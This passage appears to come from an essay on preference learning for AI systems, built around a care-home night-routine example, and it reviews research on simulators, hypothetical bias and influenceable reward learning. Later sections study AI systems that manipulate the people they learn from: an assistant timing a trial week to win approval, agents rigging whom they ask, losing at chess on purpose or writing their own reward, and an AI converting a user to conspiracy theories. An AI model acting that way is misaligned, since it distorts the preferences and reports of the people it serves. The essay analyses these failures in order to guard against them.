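Suppose a hospital will accept a plan that falls 20 points short of the best, and a perfect simulator would let the method guarantee this with 100 questions. If simulator error uses up 5 of the 20 points, the answers have to bring the remaining shortfall down to 15, which takes about 178 questions. If the error uses up 10 points, it takes 400, and at 15 points it takes 1,600. At 20 points, no number of questions is enough for the guarantee. (The plan might still turn out well by luck, since an error in the simulator can cancel one in the reward model.)

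The experiments compared Sim-OPRL with a method that asks about recorded behaviour and one that acts in the task environment and asks about the results. The table gives the average number of questions each needed to get within 20 points of the best score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Recorded behaviour | Sim-OPRL | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
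| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Acting needs the fewest questions because the agent also learns about the environment as it acts. But each question compares two courses of treatment, so asking those 75 questions in a real hospital could mean experimenting on up to 150 patients. Asking an expert 150 more questions seems better than doing that. However, the sepsis patients were simulated, so the experiment shows how the methods compare when the truth is already written into a program.

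Penalising uncertainty can also lead an agent to choose the worse action. In an example from Pace and colleagues, one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Because the records are limited, the simulators' estimates range from 10 to 90 per cent for the better action and from 40 to 60 per cent for the worse one. A cautious agent compares the lowest estimates, 10 and 40, and picks the worse action. An assistant that learned only from nights on routine A, with its two-hourly checks, would probably stay with A for the same reason, even if the residents would much prefer the sensor.

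### Letting a person drive inside the simulator

ReQueST's search for informative trajectories takes a lot of computation, and the person has to wait while it runs. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) replaced the search with a human player, in a method they call DROPJ.

They tested it on the same racing game. They trained a simulator on recordings of 600 drives, and then a person drove a car inside it with the arrow keys, exploring freely and going off the road on purpose. DROPJ cut these drives into short clips and showed them in pairs to a labeller, who judged whether each clip was safe and gave a preference only if both were.

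These extra answers, the "justifications" in the paper's title, give the reward model information about why one clip is better. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1, meaning people should choose it every time. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap in scores of about 1.1, while training on a label of 1 keeps widening the gap. The reward model therefore learns to score leaving the road much lower than driving slowly.

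DROPJ took far less of the person's time than ReQueST did in the same game:

| | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the clips | 242 minutes of waiting | 5 minutes of driving |
| Answers | 3,675 labels | 500 comparisons |
| Answering | 102 minutes | 66 minutes |

Most of the time saved is waiting time, which a faster computer would also shorten. The person's drives were also more varied than the clips from ReQueST's search. When Kazantzidis and colleagues kept ReQueST's labels and changed only the source of the clips, the car's score rose, but with ten test drives per method, the increase could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). The car's time on the grass did not change.

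The larger improvements came from comparisons and justifications. DROPJ's car scored significantly higher and spent less time on the grass than a car trained on the same kind of human driving with simple labels. It also stayed off the grass better than cars trained on comparisons without justifications. The best of those cars still scored higher, because DROPJ's car slowed down for bends. There is no direct statistical test of DROPJ against ReQueST.

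The human evidence comes from very few people. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe one main labeller and a second who repeated the work. The car trained on the second labeller's answers never touched the grass and averaged 2,086 points, which did not differ significantly from the score of the car trained on the main labeller's answers. A standard agent that trained in the actual game reached about 2,800 points, after spending about 50,000 steps on the grass.

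The two labellers disagreed on only about 2 per cent of the safety questions that both answered, but on 23 per cent of the choices between two safe clips. Both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, often because the simulator had produced something impossible or the clips were too hard to judge. DROPJ still worked well when the researchers deliberately corrupted 60 per cent of the choices between safe clips. Wrong answers about safety were much more harmful, and the car failed to drive properly once more than about 15 per cent of the safety answers were wrong.

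In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the researchers changed the car's priorities by adjusting the labels. When they gave the grass slightly more weight than the potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and when they reversed the weights, it did the opposite. In the care home, somebody would have to decide how bad a fall is compared with a panic attack before the assistant could learn from these justifications.

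### Where do the recordings come from?

Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during training, but they don't count the recordings, some of which deliberately show unsafe driving so that the simulator would have examples of going off the road. Reddy's random explorer could also run into danger, and Rahtz's contractors fell off the edge. Gathering the data was harmless in all three projects only because it happened in a game.

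Reddy and colleagues reply that one simulator can serve many later tasks, which spreads the harm of building it across them. Developers can also use records of past accidents, which injures nobody further. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging mild versions of accidents, such as a vehicle that stops gently against a foam barrier, or a robot that drops plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. These are sensible ways to teach a simulator about collisions and breakages, but other harms, such as an old woman lying on the floor all night, are harder to stage in a mild form.

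The care home's records all come from routine A, under which a carer takes at most about two hours to find a resident who has fallen, so they contain no case of a resident who waited six hours. A simulator trained on them will still predict what happens in the sixth hour, and the simulated night may look as convincing as any other. In Pace's formula, C is very large, so the guarantee may be worthless.

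A human judge can sometimes supply knowledge that the recordings lack. Rahtz's agent avoided falls without any recordings of them because the contractors knew that an edge was dangerous. This works if the danger is visible before it does harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. Similarly, a simulated night with a broken sensor looks just like a peaceful one until morning, so a nurse watching it would probably label it good.

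Simulating people is also harder than simulating a racetrack. The simulator would have to predict whether a resident sleeps, panics or tries to get up alone, and residents react differently. The 3D arena required 15,000 recordings of a few seconds each. A corridor of ten residents provides 3,650 resident-nights a year, so collecting 15,000 would take about four years, and by then new residents would have replaced many of the original ones.

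Labelling also gets harder. A person can see at a glance that a car is on the grass, but Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge behaviour whose effects unfold over a long time, such as a sequence of drug treatments. Even a perfect simulation of a night on routine B would mislead the assistant if residents judged it differently from a real night.

### Learning only by acting

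*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an agent that starts with no recordings, simulator or reward model, and learns all it needs by acting and asking questions. It builds a simulator as it goes and uses it to compare possible plans before each action, but its questions are about behaviour it has actually carried out.

Sim-OPRL lowers a plan's score when its models are uncertain about the plan, whereas UBP2 raises it. Suppose the assistant expects routine A to score 0 per resident-month, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and routine B to score −0.2, with an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting the uncertainty gives A −0.1 and B −1.2, so the assistant keeps A. Adding it gives A 0.1 and B 0.8, so the assistant tries B on a resident, even though it expects her to be worse off.

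Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on simulated robot arms that handle objects, with a program answering the questions. In most tasks it succeeded earlier than methods that didn't seek out uncertainty in this way. They also proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, UBP2's total regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts. The world resets after every attempt, so a mistake spoils only that attempt. The researchers mention unsafe environments as a reason to learn from few attempts, but the formula the agent uses to choose its actions has no separate term for harm.

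Acting in the world is a good way to learn for a robot arm that might knock over a block. It avoids the main weakness of learned simulators, because the agent collects data about the situations its records would have left out. A learned simulator can get some of the same benefit from a small amount of acting. Kazantzidis and colleagues expect that a handful of new real recordings and preferences would usually be enough to update their system after a modest change in conditions. The care home could likewise add a few nights on routine B to its records, but it would have to try the routine on some of its residents.

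## Do hypothetical answers predict real choices?

Before the care home tries routine B on anyone, its assistant can describe the routine or show a simulated night, and ask the residents what they would choose. Their answers are useful only if they would choose the same way for a real night. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving some people a hypothetical choice and others the same choice with real money, or what looks like real pain, at stake. They call a systematic difference between the two groups' choices "hypothetical bias".

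### What people say they would pay

Much of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method for pricing things that nobody sells, such as a clean river. Researchers describe the thing and ask people what they would pay for it. They measure the bias in these hypothetical answers by comparing them with what people pay when the same offer is real.

In 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of what people said they would pay to what they actually paid was 1.35, lower than the factor of two or three that many economists had believed. A few studies found very large ratios, which pull the average well above the median. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

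The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is smaller for ordinary shopping. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21 per cent. People who would really pay £10 for something might therefore say anything from about £12 to £20, depending on the item and on which summary is more accurate.

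Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for expensive products and specialty goods. The bias was also larger when researchers inferred a price from people's choices between products than when they asked people directly what they would pay. Marketing researchers had assumed that the indirect methods were less biased. Preference learners also infer scores from comparisons, so they may have the same problem.

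Consistent exaggeration would do little harm to a learner that only needs a ranking. If residents' families doubled every price, their favourite would still come first. But exaggeration that varies between options can change the ranking. Suppose the families would really pay £20 for a familiar night light and £15 for an unfamiliar bed sensor, but overstate the first by 20 per cent and the second by 100 per cent. They would say £24 and £30, and the assistant would rank the sensor first.

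### Money or someone else's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would give up money to spare a stranger pain. Each participant received £20 and made 20 decisions about electric shocks to a person in another room. Paying £1 prevented a shock, paying less made it weaker, and paying nothing left it at full strength. At the end a computer would multiply the remaining money by up to ten, so someone who kept all of it could win £200. Participants met the stranger first, felt a mild shock themselves, and watched the stranger's hand on video after each decision. The stranger was in fact working with the researchers, and the videos were prerecorded.

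The 20 people who faced this choice kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some money. Another 26 people, who just read a short description of the choice, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7 per cent said they would keep any. Of 88 others who heard about the experiment, 74 per cent wrongly predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more realistic in stages:

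| Version | People | 20 separate decisions | Met the stranger and felt a shock | Money and shocks seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26 | No | No | No |
| Longer description | 63 | No | No | No |
| Trial by trial | 18 | Yes | No | No |
| Near-real | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People said they would keep more at each stage, and the near-real group kept about as much as the real group. But those two groups were so small that the true difference between them could be about £3 in either direction.

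FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people given only a bare description have to imagine the situation, and that a moral rule then influences them more than imaginary money does. Some of the gap may also arise because the short description asked for one decision about the whole £20, while the real version split it into 20 small ones. Someone might hold back 60 pence from a stranger 20 times but be ashamed to hold back £12 at once.

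Either way, the most accurate imaginary version included some real experiences, such as the sample shock. The care home could do something similar. A resident might learn more from lying in the dark for ten minutes while a sensor alarm sounds down the corridor than from another page of description.

### Five mice or one

FeldmanHall's participants were tempted by money. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) removed that temptation in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, which adapted the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

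In one experiment, each student at Ghent University entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter said that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16 per cent did not press the button. Of 83 students who only read about it, 34 per cent said they would not press it.

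Some students doubted that the shock in the real version would happen. When asked afterwards, students put the chance that no shock would come at 55 per cent on average. But only 12 had been certain of it, and most students had felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm than hypothetical answers suggested. Causing harm earned them money in the first experiment and reduced the number of animals in pain in the second. A learner that assumed, based on the first result, that real choices are generally more selfish than stated ones could not explain the second.

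Both results concern averages. Learning a person's preferences also requires knowing whether that person's answers predict their choices. The students had earlier judged ten imaginary dilemmas, such as the train. Those judgements predicted what students said about the imaginary mice but had no clear relation to what they did with the real ones. The judgements did predict how much the students doubted their decision.

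Evans and Brandt pointed out a flaw in this seemingly strong evidence against hypothetical questions. One relation was statistically significant and the other was not, which does not show that the two differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study had too few people to settle the matter.

A later, larger experiment gave a clearer answer. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether two volunteers or a third would get a painful shock, and this time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately predict" the real choices. In his essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes what appears to be the same experiment and calls the connection "only very modest".

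Each participant then watched the shocks and made the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain, yet Bostyn says that the first decision did not predict the second. These two findings are compatible if one option was much more popular. For example, if 80 per cent of people chose it each time, regardless of their earlier choice, 32 per cent would switch.

So a real choice can also be a poor predictor of the next real choice. Some participants cared about who had already suffered, and others thought that two people in pain at least had each other. An assistant that recorded only "shock one" or "shock two" would have missed both reasons. In the care home, a resident who agrees to test a new routine in March may refuse in June because she thinks it is somebody else's turn.

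### A quiz with real losers

In the mouse experiment, people's choices changed when the situation became real. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) found that judgements about what somebody else should do can change too.

The researchers first gave 1,215 people one of several imaginary dilemmas. In some, a game show was about to knock out five contestants, who would lose their winnings. A man called Peter could save them by pressing a button that knocked out a different contestant. Peter was either a contestant with nothing at stake in the decision or a member of the audience. People were more inclined to say he should press the button if he was in the audience.

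The researchers then ran the quiz for real, with 202 people and prizes of at least £10. In this version, 67 per cent of observers said that a player should press the button, but only 47 per cent said that an audience member should. The role of the person deciding still mattered, but in the opposite direction from the hypothetical quiz.

The statistical evidence for the reversal is weak. In the imaginary version with £10 prizes, the closest match to the real quiz, the effect of Peter's role just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). In the real quiz, the effect was significant when the researchers sorted observers into yes and no (p = 0.046), but not when they used the full ratings (p = 0.075). Bostyn and Roets add that losing money received in the experiment is a different kind of harm from pain.

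The quiz also showed a gap between judgment and action. About 78 per cent of the people who had the button pressed it, while 57 per cent of observers with a definite opinion said they should press it. On average, both groups rated pressing it as slightly more wrong than right.

### Reading the gaps

Researchers often treat choosing to harm one and spare five as a sign of "consequentialist" reasoning, which judges an act by its results. They treat refusing as a sign of "deontological" reasoning, which follows rules such as never causing harm. Bostyn and colleagues used these labels, so their result seemed to show that people reason differently when a dilemma is real.

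In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue that the labels depend on three untested assumptions: people use only these two kinds of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes a mistake. A student who did not press the button may have been following a rule, but she may also have frozen or run out of time.

They suggest a simpler explanation. Perhaps everyone weighs the two outcomes the same way in both versions, and the real situation only changes how much of a difference they need before they act. Statisticians call this a change in response bias. The share who pressed rose from 66 per cent in the imaginary version to 84 per cent in the real one. If the strength of people's inclination to press follows a normal distribution, and they press when it passes a threshold, then lowering the threshold by about 0.6 standard deviations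 would produce that rise.

The explanation is plausible, but the mouse data cannot confirm it, because a single percentage from each version is consistent with either a lower threshold or a stronger concern for the five mice. Quinlan and Cohen also favour their own rival theory, in which response bias plays a large part. Their warning about labels is still useful to anyone building a preference learner. If the assistant decides from one answer that a resident "is a consequentialist", it may wrongly predict many of the resident's other choices.

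Researchers also disagree about whether a learner should rely on real choices or hypothetical answers. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) object that Bostyn and colleagues recorded what students did with the mice without asking whether they thought it was right. People who keep £12 while a stranger gets shocks may wish they had kept less. If so, their hypothetical answers are closer to the values they would defend. Gold and colleagues suggest that some people may have pressed the button out of weakness of will.

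I don't think a learner should always treat the real choice as the true preference. A resident's choices after real nights are probably the better evidence of what she wants for her own sleep, but a calm answer given in advance may be better evidence for a rule about how residents should treat each other.

### Getting more honest answers

Economists have tried to shrink the gap by giving people a reason to tell the truth. Under one payment rule, you state the most you would pay for something, and a machine draws a price at random. If the price is at or below your figure, you must buy at that price. Otherwise you buy nothing. Suppose the thing is worth £8 to you. Your best answer is then £8, whatever price the machine draws. If you say £12 and it draws £10, you lose £2, and if you say £5 and it draws £6, you miss a gain of £2.

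The rule requires a real sale, and a clean river can't be sold, so surveys about public goods often imitate a referendum. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists think a single yes-or-no question rewards truthful answers if the survey could affect the decision and if everyone would have to pay should the proposal pass. If the proposal would cost each household £20, someone who values it at £30 has no reason to say no, and someone who values it at £10 has no reason to say yes. But each answer shows only whether a person's value is above or below £20, so the estimates can be imprecise.

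The chance that an answer takes effect can be small. In the real quiz, the researchers carried out only one randomly chosen person's decision. The care home could ask ten residents to choose a routine, then draw one name and give that resident her choice for a week.

Both methods make a query partly enacted. They expose fewer people to a bad outcome, but somebody still has to pay the price or live through the week. They also only reward a resident for reporting her best guess, so a stronger incentive will not help if she has no idea how she would sleep without the checks.

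Warning people about the bias, which economists call "cheap talk", is much cheaper. In a typical script, researchers say that people in surveys often promise more than they would really pay, suggest why, and ask respondents to answer as if they were in a shop. One script cites an earlier study in which 80 per cent of people said they would buy a product, but only 43 per cent did when it went on sale.

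*Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reviewed 172 articles that used such warnings and published the wording. Only 12 tested whether the warning worked. Three found that it did, five found that it did not, and four had mixed results. In the study closest to the care home's problem, which asked people with rheumatoid arthritis about treatments, the warning reduced the bias for some features of a treatment but not others.

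These results are hard to interpret because several of the studies had no real purchases to compare with. The researchers count a warning as a success if it lowers the prices people state, although the new prices could be too low. In one study that included real purchases of mandarin oranges, there was no bias for the warning to correct. Xhakollari and colleagues call for more studies that compare answers with a warning, answers without one, and real choices.

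A warning also has to shift people's answers in the right direction. Economists know that people usually overstate what they would pay, but nobody knows whether residents overrate or underrate a night without checks. A warning based on common sense could make their answers less accurate, as it would have in the shock experiment, where three-quarters of the people surveyed guessed the direction wrong.

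More believable questions may also help hypothetical answers predict real choices. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) used dilemmas based on real events, such as a French decision about when doctors may take organs from dying patients. Their 789 participants found these dilemmas more realistic than the usual trolley problems and became more involved in them. This is encouraging because earlier research had found that trolley problems amuse many people, but they did not check the answers against real choices.

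### Can a language model answer instead?

Some researchers have used language models to answer surveys in place of people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a model that answered surveys as that person. The models matched people's answers to a long-running social survey about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time, so the models were 85 per cent as accurate as the people at reproducing those answers.

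A team at Columbia University ran a broader test in 2025, with 19 studies on many topics. Its simulated people were about 75 per cent accurate, but models given only a person's basic demographics matched that. The correlation between the simulated and real answers was about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

A model's predictions can be highly accurate even if they correlate poorly with people's ratings. Suppose half of the residents rate routine B at 2 out of 5 and the other half rate it at 4. A model that predicts 3 for everyone is always off by one point on a scale with a four-point range, so it is 75 per cent accurate. It gets the average right but cannot distinguish residents who like B from those who don't.

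Simulated respondents are therefore more promising for predicting averages than for predicting individuals. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the average effects found in 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.85. To give each resident the routine she prefers, the care home needs to know individual preferences as well as the average.

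The Columbia team's simulations were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. None of these tests was about care home residents. Many residents are very old or have dementia, and they have probably written little of the text that models learn from. Newer models may do better than those tested, but no model can infer a preference that isn't reflected at all in the information it has about a person.

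Developers can also unintentionally produce the result they expect. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of a test of whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The versions differed in details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of unusual answers, and the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

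Each new version of the instructions takes seconds and costs pennies to try, so a developer could keep rewording them until the simulated residents liked routine B, while sincerely believing that she was fixing mistakes. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish the exact model, instructions and planned analysis before they start, and report how many versions they tried. This would let readers see how much rewording took place, but it would not make the simulated answers more accurate.

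Most of these tests compare the model's answers with what people said in surveys, so even a model that matched those answers perfectly would share their bias. Suppose the simulated answers correlate at 0.2 with residents' stated answers, and the stated answers correlate at 0.5 with residents' real choices. If the simulated answers contain no other information about those choices, their correlation with them is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

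### What people have to live through

A hypothetical answer is probably good enough when the person has experienced both options, has little to gain by answering untruthfully, and only has to say which she prefers. A resident who has eaten breakfast at seven and at nine can tell the assistant which she likes better, so the assistant doesn't need to experiment with her schedule. Small errors also matter less here, because she can change her mind the next day.

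A resident's answers deserve less trust when the option is unfamiliar or sets her own comfort against someone else's. She may sincerely say that she wouldn't mind a neighbour's alarm if she has never heard it at three in the morning. For choices like this, a realistic simulation is worth the extra effort, and the home should check some of the answers against real behaviour.

Even a good simulation may not be enough for some outcomes. People using an exoskeleton had to walk in it to know which step felt right. Pain and tiredness are hard to imagine accurately, and the effects of poor sleep build up over many nights, so a ten-minute simulation in the dark cannot reproduce them.

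People's preferences about an experience can still change after they have lived through it. In 1984 Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported on women's views on anaesthesia before, during and after childbirth. A month before the birth, they tended to want to avoid it. During active labour they shifted towards pain relief, and a month after the birth they had shifted back. All of these answers were the women's own, but only those given during labour came from women in pain. The care home has a similar problem if a resident begs for company at two in the morning and says at breakfast that she slept well.

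The home can check how far to trust its own residents' answers by asking a few of them about routine B, letting them try it, and counting how many still give the same answer. With so few residents, the result would be imprecise. If eight out of ten gave the same answer, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, so the value of a further test would still be very uncertain.

Another home that has already switched from routine A to routine B may be an easier source of experience. Its residents can compare the two from memory, so nobody has to go through a new test. But they would be a biased sample, because it would exclude anyone who hated routine B enough to move out or was badly hurt under it.

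## What if the query changes the preference?

Suppose a resident says she wants routine A, with checks every two hours. She then tries routine B, which uses a bed sensor instead, for a week and says she would rather keep the sensor. She may have learned during the week what a quiet night is like. If she had always wanted good sleep and misjudged which routine would give it to her, her second answer corrects her first. Or the week may have changed what she wants. Perhaps she used to value company at night and now cares less about it, in which case both answers were true when she gave them.

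The assistant may also have steered her. If it earns points for satisfied residents, and B is easier to run because it needs fewer carers, it benefits when residents like B. It could start her week on B just after a tiring outing, when she would sleep well under any routine.

The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) distinguishes experiences that teach someone what something is like from those that change her utility function (the scores she gives to outcomes) without teaching her anything new. The assistant can't easily tell which has happened, because it gets the same two answers either way.

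### Choosing whom to ask

Learning is influenceable when the agent's own actions can affect which preferences it ends up attributing to people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They define two safeguards:

- Learning is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change.
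- Learning is unriggable if the agent cannot change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. If it can, the learning is riggable.

In symbols, the average under a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is

Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h)

where h is a complete record of what the agent did and saw, and R̄(h) is the average reward function it would infer from that record. Learning is unriggable if this sum is the same for every policy. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still be influenceable.

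One example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 point to a child who wants to be a doctor.

| What the child knows beforehand | Type of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on what | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
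| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | None on average, but it decides the career whenever the parents disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks its own career |

Now suppose the parents disagree and a fair coin decides which one the child asks. The answer is "banker" half the time whatever the child does, so the expected bias is gone. If the child cannot tamper with the coin or with which parent each side stands for, the influence is gone too.

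Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show that an agent can still influence a learning process that is unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. With or without the swap, white and black are equally likely to be the side whose win earns the point, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

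The care home could have the same problem. Suppose a resident wants B, her daughter wants her to have A, and a weekly coin toss determines whether the corridor gets an extra carer, who makes A easy to run. Before the toss, the assistant decides to ask the daughter if there is an extra carer and the resident if there isn't. Each woman decides half the time, so a simple count would show no bias, yet the assistant always gets the answer that is easier to satisfy.

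Riggable learning can even make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child adopts. If she will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would score higher by the standards of either career, because it avoids the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under unriggable learning never acts against every possible goal in this way.

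They also trained agents in a gridworld with money on one square and a stethoscope on another. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career a 50 per cent chance, so taking the money seemed worth 4.9 points after the penalty for moving, though by the parents' standard it was worth −0.1. A preference learner that could predict an unwelcome answer might also avoid the question.

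One remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could then write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it.

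If the default in the care home is what the resident would have said without any test, the assistant has to pursue the guess of someone who has never tried B. A better default is what she would say after an ordinary week on B, at a time the nurse chose. The assistant could then learn from her experience but would gain nothing by picking a tiring week. But the developers would have to define all this in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

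### When the reward function moves

The remedy works best if the resident has one set of preferences to uncover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In the usual model, an agent's action changes the state of the world, s, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In theirs, the action can also change θ, which stands for everything that affects the person's judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability of what happens next is

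T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where a is the action and the dashes mark the new values. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet. His assistant could persuade him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet.

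Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. Five of them can reward unwanted influence:

| Whose preferences count | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Convert Bob, since his later enjoyment outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the end | Convert Bob even if there is time for only one exposure |
| The person's at the start | Keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he began as one, or push Derek into poetry |
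| Those the person would have had without the AI | Push Derek into poetry |
| The person's at the next moment only | Show clickbait, which pleases people once and then costs their trust |

A developer could instead choose one set of preferences as correct, but somebody would have to justify the choice, and the AI might still push Derek into poetry to satisfy those preferences.

The other two notions are too cautious. One forbids the AI from making the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without it. The other allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose a resident now scores a night on B one point below a night on A, but would score B one point above A after trying it. By her present preferences, a single night on B is worse than none, so the assistant is not allowed to test B.

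Like side-effect penalties, both cautious rules need a baseline. In the care home, the baseline is routine A, which has been shaping the residents' preferences for years. A resident whose carer has checked on her every two hours may like the checks because she is used to them. A rule that protects her preferences from B's influence therefore preserves the effect A has already had on them.

We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is bad. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who hates her first swimming lesson but loves the rest, and most people would approve of those lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept a very cautious system or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this judgement central by treating alignment as measuring and governing how AI shapes people's preferences.

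### Are questions any more neutral?

Rewording a question can shift people's answers a little. The 2026 version of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments that found this, in which people compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point per move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. People could judge a route by the points it collected or by the quality of the driver's decisions. These can conflict, for instance when the vehicle picks up a coin while heading the wrong way.

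When the researchers displayed one of these measures beside each route, people's choices moved towards it. Training ten people to use a measure also moved their choices towards it, whichever measure it was. But when trained people played a different game, only those who had learned to count points still showed a clear effect.

Rewording the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards counting points. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, neither new wording moved people significantly towards its intended measure, but one moved them significantly towards a different measure. Only nine or ten people saw each wording, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

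The researchers had taught everyone the game's rewards, and they say they were changing how people expressed their preferences, not what they valued. That difference is real for the person, but the learner receives only the answers and could fit a different reward model to each wording of the query.

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over three to five sessions. They changed their answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, and others seemed to vary at random.

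This makes a change of mind after a test harder to interpret. If each of ten residents had a 20 per cent chance of switching for no particular reason, there would be a 62 per cent chance that at least two switched, even if the week on B had no effect. The home could check how often this happens by also asking some residents twice without changing their routine.

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes limiting the influence of questions by basing a person's preferences on how she would react to one short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email. The prompt must be the first in a given period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones have not changed her mind. It may raise an issue she has never considered, but it should not turn her into a different kind of person. Nobody could give her every possible prompt, so the AI would have to estimate most of her reactions.

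*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) imagines asking someone to price a small violin. The answers depend on the time of day and on whether the question calls the violin "handmade". A learner that knew all these hypothetical answers could average them, or work out which ones best represent the person. In practice, it gets one or two answers before the questions start to change the person's attitude, and has to infer the rest from how they value other things.

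A reader of the post objected that people's opinions usually improve as they think longer, so their later answers may be more valid than their first. The objection is stronger for a night routine, because one-step hypotheticals limit the learner's influence partly by leaving out the experience that carrying out a query is meant to provide.

### Trying both in random order

Medical researchers have a partial answer in the crossover trial. Each patient takes both treatments in random order, with a break called a washout between them to let the effects of the first fade. Because each patient serves as her own comparison, the trial may need fewer people. But the illness should be chronic and stable, according to *Lesson 15* of a Penn State online statistics course. If the first treatment cures a patient, the second can't be tested on her.

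The main danger is carry-over, in which the first treatment still affects the patient during the second. Suppose residents would rate a week on A at 5 out of 10 and a week on B at 7, and the home randomly splits them into two groups:

| Effect of the order | A first | B first | Estimated advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, then 7 | 7, then 5 | 2 |
| The second week scores 1 lower, whichever routine it is | 5, then 6 | 7, then 4 | 2 |
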